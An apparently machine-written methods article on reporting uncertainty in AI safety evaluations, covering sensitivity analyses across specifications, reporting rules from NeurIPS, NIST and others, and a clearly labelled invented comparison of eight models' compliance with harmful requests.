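In a separate experiment, 150 AI agents independently analysed the same stock-market data. Their estimates of the trend in trading volume varied widely, and 95% of the variance came from the choice between counting the shares traded and counting their value in dollars. Both measures are common, but they track different quantities, and their trends differ when the share price changes. A wide range of estimates can therefore mean that the evaluator has not defined what to measure.

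### Two studies with 48 specifications

*GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, reports that its conclusions held across 48 specifications. It asked 20 models to answer in different roles, such as adviser or judge of someone else's behaviour, and used Kendall's W to measure how well the models' rankings agreed between roles and between topics. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. The 48 are apparently eight specifications for each of six results. The widest of the six ranges of W was 0.716 to 0.741, and the narrowest was 0.4970 to 0.4976.

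These narrow ranges are good evidence that details of data handling did not matter. The eight specifications kept or removed one duplicate among 225 items, averaged the answers in one of two ways, and kept or dropped items with fewer than five valid runs. None of these changes could have had much effect, because fewer than 2% of the English answers were unusable and most models gave almost identical answers in every run.

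The paper states that it did not vary the wording of prompts or the scoring method. It also kept the two answer options in a fixed order. This omission is more serious because the second option was the one that raised a model's score in 91.5% of the items that could be classified, so a model that tends to choose the second option would score higher whatever its values. A small pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the details needed to judge how large an effect the pilot could have missed are no longer available.

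In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues varied choices that were more likely to change the result. They tested three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5, on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, hate speech and unnecessary refusals. They combined four prompt templates, three sampling settings, three numbers of worked examples and two scoring methods. For all three models, 48 combinations were valid on each of four benchmarks and only 12 on the fifth, CrowS-Pairs, which gives 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 scores.

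On every benchmark, the order of at least one pair of models depended on the specification. For the pair whose order varied most, the table gives the share of specifications that produced the less common order. This share can be at most 50%.

| Benchmark | All specifications | Written answers only | Option probabilities only | Standard settings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 40.7% |
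| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 40.7% |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | not possible | 25.0% | 0% |

The middle columns separate the two scoring methods. In one, a program extracts the answer from the model's text. In the other, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these methods measure different things, and under Messing's rule they would not belong in the same range. The separation matters most for TruthfulQA, where no pair changed places when the evaluators used only option probabilities. But reversals remained on all four benchmarks that allow written answers, so mixing the scoring methods does not explain them all.

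The last column leaves out step-by-step prompts and the most random sampling setting, which had weaker precedents. Without them, CrowS-Pairs shows no reversals. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, the full set of specifications produced all six possible rankings of the three models, and the standard settings produced five.

Li and colleagues say that their measure shows that reversals exist, not how large they are. Even a one-answer difference counts, which is only 0.3 points with about 295 items. If two models were equally good, chance would put each ahead in about half the specifications, so the 47.9% on TruthfulQA may partly reflect a near-tie. A report could add the largest lead that each model had over the other. The study also covers only three compressed models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, well below the current frontier.

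The two studies use the same number of specifications, but one varied details of data handling and the other varied the prompts, sampling and scoring. "Robust across 48 specifications" therefore means little unless the report lists which choices were varied.

### Three objections

A sensitivity range depends on which variants the evaluator includes, so it is not a confidence interval. Adding a variant can widen the range but never narrow it. If results under different specifications followed a bell curve, four independent ones would span about 2.1 standard deviations on average, and 48 would span about 4.5. Ranges from studies with different sets of variants are therefore not comparable, and every range should be reported with a list of its variants.

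A result from a single specification depends on the evaluator's choices too, but readers can't see how much. It is also easier to exploit. Messing estimates that if one judge with one wording did the scoring, a developer who submitted 27 versions of a model to Chatbot Arena and published only the best would gain about 56 rating points on average. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce the gain to 32 points.

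A critic can easily undermine any finding by adding absurd variants, as the faulty MMLU prompt shows. The best defence is to screen variants before seeing results. But an evaluator could also protect a weak finding by rejecting every variant that might threaten it, so someone with no stake in the result should do the screening where possible. A critic who thinks a rejected variant was reasonable can then argue for that specific variant.

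The last objection is that readers may take "the effect was significant in 75% of specifications" to mean that there is a 75% chance the effect is real. The specifications are not a random sample, and they reuse the same answers, so their results are not independent. Even a simpler measure, the share of specifications with the same sign, is easy to change. In the example with 16 specifications, the gap is positive in 12, or 75%. If the evaluator adds two more judges that score exactly like the first, the gap is positive in 28 of 32, or 88%, although the evidence is no stronger.

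In small panels, the share of specifications that are significant can also mislead. Some specifications, such as those that leave out one of the eight models, can't reach significance at all, so including them lowers the share regardless of the data. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting the size and direction of the gap in each specification instead of counting the significant ones.

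## What does a complete report look like?

After calculating the figures in the earlier sections, an evaluator must decide which to report and where. Several organisations have published rules for reporting evaluations. They all call for some measure of uncertainty but differ on what it should cover, and they wrote the rules mostly for studies other than comparisons of a few models.

### What published rules require

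NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist for each paper. One question is whether the paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other suitable information about statistical significance. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reproduces the guidelines for this question. Authors should name the source of variation, explain the calculation, state its assumptions, and say whether the bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. They should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. If they haven't checked that the errors follow a bell curve, they should describe the bar as "2-sigma" instead of claiming a 96% confidence interval.

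Authors can choose which source of variation to show. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) answers the checklist question by citing the mean and variance over 16 independent runs. Error bars based only on repeated runs leave out the uncertainty from the choice of proofs. A paper can therefore meet the NeurIPS guidelines with a correctly labelled error bar that is much too narrow for its main claim.

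The US government's rules, NIST's AI 800-2, were apparently still a draft in early October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The NIST centre responsible has changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, so later versions may appear under the new name.

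Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three practices for analysis and reporting. Evaluators should quantify uncertainty from the sampling of answers and the choice of items, consider publishing item-level results alongside the averages, and qualify their claims. According to the draft, the statistics may not account for factors such as prompt format.

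The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, object that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reports to include the variance between runs for each task. They argue that a developer can work on the tasks an agent always fails, but that nobody knows which tasks to keep away from an agent that fails different ones each time.

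*Best Practice* (July 2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per item, read logs for formatting errors and subtle refusals, and keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's.

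The International Network also recommends using separate items to adjust prompts and to run the final test. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% of the items for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test, though it adds that the absolute numbers of items matter more than the percentages. With a 200-item benchmark, a 30% share would leave 60 items for the final test. In a single run on those 60, a compliance rate of 20% would have a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 on all 200. A report should therefore give the number of items behind the final score, which may be much smaller than the number in the benchmark.

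The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, nor does it cover tests of refusal or propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It therefore excludes comparisons of how often models comply with harmful requests, although its advice on uncertainty and logs applies to such comparisons just as well.

The most specific rule on N/A answers comes from *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025), which covers the narrower field of testing language models that select papers for literature reviews. It recommends that evaluators report how consistent a model's outputs are and how many are null or invalid. A checklist for journal reviewers adds the suspected cause of the invalid outputs and the rule for handling them.

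Madeyski and colleagues include a column for the null rate in their results template. Their worked example shows 1.7%, even though retries later produced a usable answer in all of those cases. They also want the underlying counts for every model and prompt, so readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

They do not require confidence intervals when a model has classified every paper in a review, because they treat such data as a complete population. A second run could still classify some papers differently.

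Evaluators who want to avoid running a weak test can set a minimum sample in advance. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a reproducibility study of AI tools for validating software vulnerabilities, planned to test the gap between claimed and confirmed results, but to report only descriptive figures if it had fewer than ten papers. An evaluator with eight models could likewise report descriptive figures and no across-model p-value. The choice of ten is arbitrary, but setting the minimum beforehand keeps the evaluator from dropping the test because its result was disappointing.

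### How often papers report uncertainty

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited what 628 papers disclosed. AI models did most of the coding, with a human check. Between 46% and 67% of the papers reported any kind of uncertainty, and the wide range suggests that it is hard to decide what counts. Only 17% to 20% stated whether the evaluation was run more than once. This range is narrower, but the finding is more worrying, because a reader who doesn't know whether there was one run or five can't judge how much luck affected the result.

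Anand studied four sets of questions scored by a judge model and estimated that the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. These thresholds depend on the judges and the scoring method. The median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers was 0.28 points. Without the missing figures, a reader of most such papers could not tell whether the claimed improvement was larger than the noise.

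Of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues reviewed, only three gave the rate of null (N/A) outcomes. Seven gave a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval, and two examined consistency. The papers are a convenience sample, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

### An invented evaluation of eight models

In this example, which applies all the figures to one set of data, an evaluator tests four closed models, A to D, and four open-weight models, E to H. Each model gets 200 harmful requests with three runs each, or 600 planned responses. One judge model decides whether each response complied, and a refusal counts as non-compliance. A response is N/A if the judge declined to score it, it hit the length limit, or it never arrived. The evaluator decided in advance to exclude N/A responses from the main result.

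| Model | Compliant | N/A | N/A rate | Compliance rate (95% interval) | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, closed | 60 | 12 | 2% | 10.2% (7.0 to 14.6) | 10% to 12% |
| B, closed | 72 | 6 | 1% | 12.1% (8.6 to 16.8) | 12% to 13% |
| C, closed | 24 | 120 | 20% | 5.0% (2.7 to 9.0) | 4% to 24% |
| D, closed | 90 | 18 | 3% | 15.5% (11.5 to 20.5) | 15% to 18% |
| E, open-weight | 102 | 12 | 2% | 17.3% (13.1 to 22.6) | 17% to 19% |
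| F, open-weight | 84 | 30 | 5% | 14.7% (10.8 to 19.8) | 14% to 19% |
| G, open-weight | 132 | 6 | 1% | 22.2% (17.5 to 27.8) | 22% to 23% |
| H, open-weight | 108 | 60 | 10% | 20.0% (15.3 to 25.7) | 18% to 28% |

Model A's rate is 60 out of the 588 responses that the judge scored. The four closed models average 10.7% and the four open-weight models average 18.6%, a gap of 7.9 percentage points.

The intervals allow for the similarity between repeated answers to the same request. With an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.7, A's 588 responses carry as much information as 245 independent ones, and the table shows the Wilson interval for a sample of that size. A real evaluator would estimate the correlation from the data.

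The judge labeled 28, 33 and 29 of Model D's responses compliant in the three runs, and 31, 26 and 27 of Model F's. To keep the arithmetic simple, all N/A counts and the other six models' compliance counts are the same in every run. In a real evaluation, counts this regular should make the evaluator suspicious. Anand found that a service passing requests to the judge models had stored their first replies and kept returning them, so 99.8% of the supposed repeats were exact copies. The judges appeared perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the repeated response identifiers.

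#### Five ranges for one gap

The gap of 7.9 points can carry several ranges, depending on what the evaluator allows to vary.

| What varies | Range for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| The run, taking one at a time | 7.2 to 8.5 |
| The set of models, leaving out one at a time | 6.0 to 9.5 |
| Requests and runs (95% interval) | 4.7 to 11.0 |
| The scores of N/A answers (worst-case bounds) | 1.0 to 12.0 |
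| The models, as a sample (95% interval) | 1.2 to 14.5 |

Only the two marked "95% interval" are confidence intervals. The first treats the eight models as fixed and their scores as separate samples. It is probably a little too wide, because models tend to comply with the same requests. A calculation from item-level differences would account for this. The second uses only the eight compliance rates and a t-distribution.

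An evaluator could also write "7.9 ± 0.7 points", where 0.7 is the standard deviation over the three runs. With a proper label this would satisfy the NeurIPS guidelines, but it would badly mislead readers about how well the evaluator knows the gap.

The widest ranges in the table come from the N/A answers and the choice of models, and the evaluator can narrow the first of these by having a person read the answers. Model C's 120 N/A answers account for 5 of the 11 points between the worst-case bounds. If the reader finds that six of them complied, C's compliance rate is 30/600, or 5%, and the bounds on the gap narrow to 5.8 and 11.8 points. Reading those 120 responses would narrow the bounds more than another three runs of all eight models.

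Without that check, the lower bound of 1.0 isn't reassuring, because it still has sampling error. The 95% interval around it for requests and runs would be about −2.3 to 4.3 points, which includes zero.

#### One run decides significance

The exact permutation test across the eight models gives a p-value of 4/70, or 0.057. This is above the smallest possible value, 0.029, because one closed model, D, has a slightly higher rate than one open-weight model, F.

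In the first run, F complied more often than D, so every open-weight model was above every closed one and the p-value was 0.029. In each of the other two runs, D complied more often and the p-value was 0.057. An evaluator who did only the first run might well have reported a significant difference in good faith. In the third run, two more compliant responses from F, out of the 1,512 responses the judge scored, would also have made the result significant.

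Whether the gap is statistically significant also depends on the choice of test and how N/A answers are counted. A t-test on the same eight rates gives a p-value of 0.028. Counting N/A answers as compliance raises the exact p-value to 0.20, because C's rate goes from the lowest of the eight to the second highest. None of these calculations is wrong, so the plan should specify the test and the N/A rule in advance. The size of the gap varies much less between runs than its significance does, which is a good reason to report the gap first.

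### A results paragraph

With the table of eight models beside it, the main text could read:

> We tested four open-weight and four closed models on 200 harmful requests, three times each. Among responses we could score, the open-weight models complied with 18.6% of requests on average and the closed models with 10.7%, a gap of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for these eight models on similar requests is 4.7 to 11.0 points. The gap was 8.5, 7.2 and 7.9 points in the three runs, and between 6.0 and 9.5 points when we left out one model at a time. We could not score 5.5% of responses, including 20% of Model C's. Depending on their true scores, the gap could be from 1.0 to 12.0 points before accounting for sampling error. We used one judge and one wording of each request, and do not know how much either choice affects the gap. We also planned one test across models, which we treat as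 exploratory because eight models give it little power. The exact permutation p-value was 0.057 (the smallest possible was 0.029), and a t-based 95% interval for the gap was 1.2 to 14.5 points. We chose well-known models, not a random sample, so the gap may differ for other models.

The first paragraph makes a claim about eight named models, and the second covers what those models suggest about others. The evaluator separates the two claims because the evidence for each is so different. The interval in the second paragraph excludes zero although the p-value is above 0.05. Readers may find this odd, so the appendix should explain that the interval relies on the rates in each group following a bell curve, while the exact test does not.

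The sentence about the judge is easy to leave out because it reports no result, but without it, readers who see a list of checks may assume that the evaluator checked everything important. In the AILuminate study described earlier, the judges' strictness was the largest source of uncertainty, so a second judge would be the most useful addition to this evaluation. The evaluator could run one on the saved responses.

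One sentence is enough for the abstract: "In an exploratory comparison, four open-weight models complied with harmful requests more often than four closed models (18.6% versus 10.7%), but unscored responses leave the size of the gap uncertain."

### An overclaiming version

The same data could also produce this paragraph:

> (a) Open-weight models are less safe than closed models. (b) Across 4,800 responses, they complied with 18.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.0% for closed models (p < 10⁻¹²). (c) The difference was also significant when we compared models instead of responses (p = 0.029). (d) Model C was the safest, complying with only 5.0% of harmful requests. (e) Our findings were robust to repeated runs and to the choice of models. (f) Releasing a model's weights therefore weakens its safeguards.

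Every number in the report can be calculated correctly from the data, but the report leaves out information readers need, and its author draws faulty conclusions from the numbers.

| Sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| (a) | Eight hand-picked models cannot establish a claim about all open-weight and closed models. Compliance with 200 requests is also only one part of safety. |
| (b) | The test treats every response as independent, although they come from eight models and 200 requests. The judge scored only 4,536 of the 4,800 responses. |
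| (c) | The p-value comes from the first run alone. All three runs together give 0.057. |
| (d) | C has an N/A rate of 20%, so its compliance rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. The bounds of six of the other seven models lie entirely within that range. |
| (e) | "Robust" replaces the figures. The gap stayed positive, but the verdict in (c) changed between runs, and the evaluator never varied the judge or the wording. |
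| (f) | Developers did not decide at random which weights to release. The groups may also differ in safety training, size or age. |

Pooling also changes the average. The closed models' rate is 11.0% in (b) but 10.7% in the careful version, because pooling gives less weight to models with more N/A answers. Model C has by far the most N/A answers and the lowest measured rate, so giving it less weight raises the average. The effect is small here, but it could be large in a panel where several models have high N/A rates.

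Sentence (c) would be hard to catch without the results of all three runs, so those results belong in the main text whenever the verdict differs between runs. Whoever wrote (c) may not have meant to mislead. They may have written the paragraph after the first run and then treated the next two as a check on the average, which hardly changed.

### What goes in the main text and what in an appendix

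*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) separates what researchers must report from what they should report. It also specifies whether each item belongs in the paper or may go in outside material, such as an online archive. It leaves authors and journals to decide what goes in the main text and what goes in an appendix.

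For an evaluation of only a few models, a sensible rule is to put anything that could change a reader's conclusion in the main text, and anything needed to check or repeat the work in the appendix.

| Subject | Main text | Appendix or online archive |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Names, number, and how the evaluator chose them | Exact versions, providers, settings, dates, and known relations between models |
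| Claim | Whether it covers these models or models in general, and whether it is exploratory | The dated plan, departures from it, and every test |
| Scores | Each model's rate with its interval, and the gap with its interval | Item-level scores |
| Across-model test | The exact p-value and the smallest possible one | Results of other reasonable tests |
| N/A answers | The rate for each model and condition, the rule, and worst-case bounds | Causes, retries, and results under other rules |
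| Repeats | The number of runs and the main result in each | Scores by run, changed verdicts, and evidence that repeats were new responses |
| Sensitivity | The range, what varied, and what did not | Every specification, including rejected ones |
| Judge | Which judge, and its agreement with people | Instructions, logs, and the responses that people checked |

If all the N/A rates are below 1% and the bounds hardly change the result, one sentence can replace the column of N/A rates. If the runs agree closely, the main text can give their range and leave the separate results to the appendix. The evaluator should not move a figure to the appendix because it is inconvenient, as C's N/A rate would be in the invented evaluation.

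Evaluators should also check for N/A results from the judge. In Anand's study, some judges that reason at length returned empty replies because their output limit was too low. These judges dropped out of the panel, but the reported design did not change. An evaluator with several judges should therefore report how many usable scores each one produced.

Some researchers think full disclosure is too much to require of authors. Baltes and colleagues contrast their own approach with that of Navarro and colleagues, whose guidelines for research on human-computer interaction take account of authors' time, costs and page limits. Those guidelines recommend disclosing prompts according to how central they are to the claims. That compromise is reasonable for prompts used in minor steps, but less reasonable for the figures in the main-text column above, which fit in one table and two paragraphs. The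 appendix can be as long as necessary because few readers will need all of it.

The online archive deserves more care than it usually gets. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 software engineering papers on language models, 18 of which used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five of the 18 sets of materials were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Some of these failures are unavoidable because providers change and withdraw models, but saved model responses would still let readers recalculate the scores.

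Publishing the saved responses from a test of harmful requests is risky because the compliant ones may contain usable instructions. The evaluator can instead publish the scores, run numbers and N/A causes for every response, and give the text only to researchers who need to check the judge. Anyone could still recompute the rates, bounds, exact p-value and leave-one-model-out results from those scores.

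Most of this is easier if the evaluator starts the report before there are any results. The International Network's definition of preregistration includes reviewing and approving draft reports before work on the model begins. For a small panel, the draft can be the results paragraph above, with blanks in place of the numbers, and an empty table. If the draft already includes "We could not score __% of responses, including __% of Model __'s", the evaluator will record N/A answers from the first run and would have to delete that sentence to hide them.
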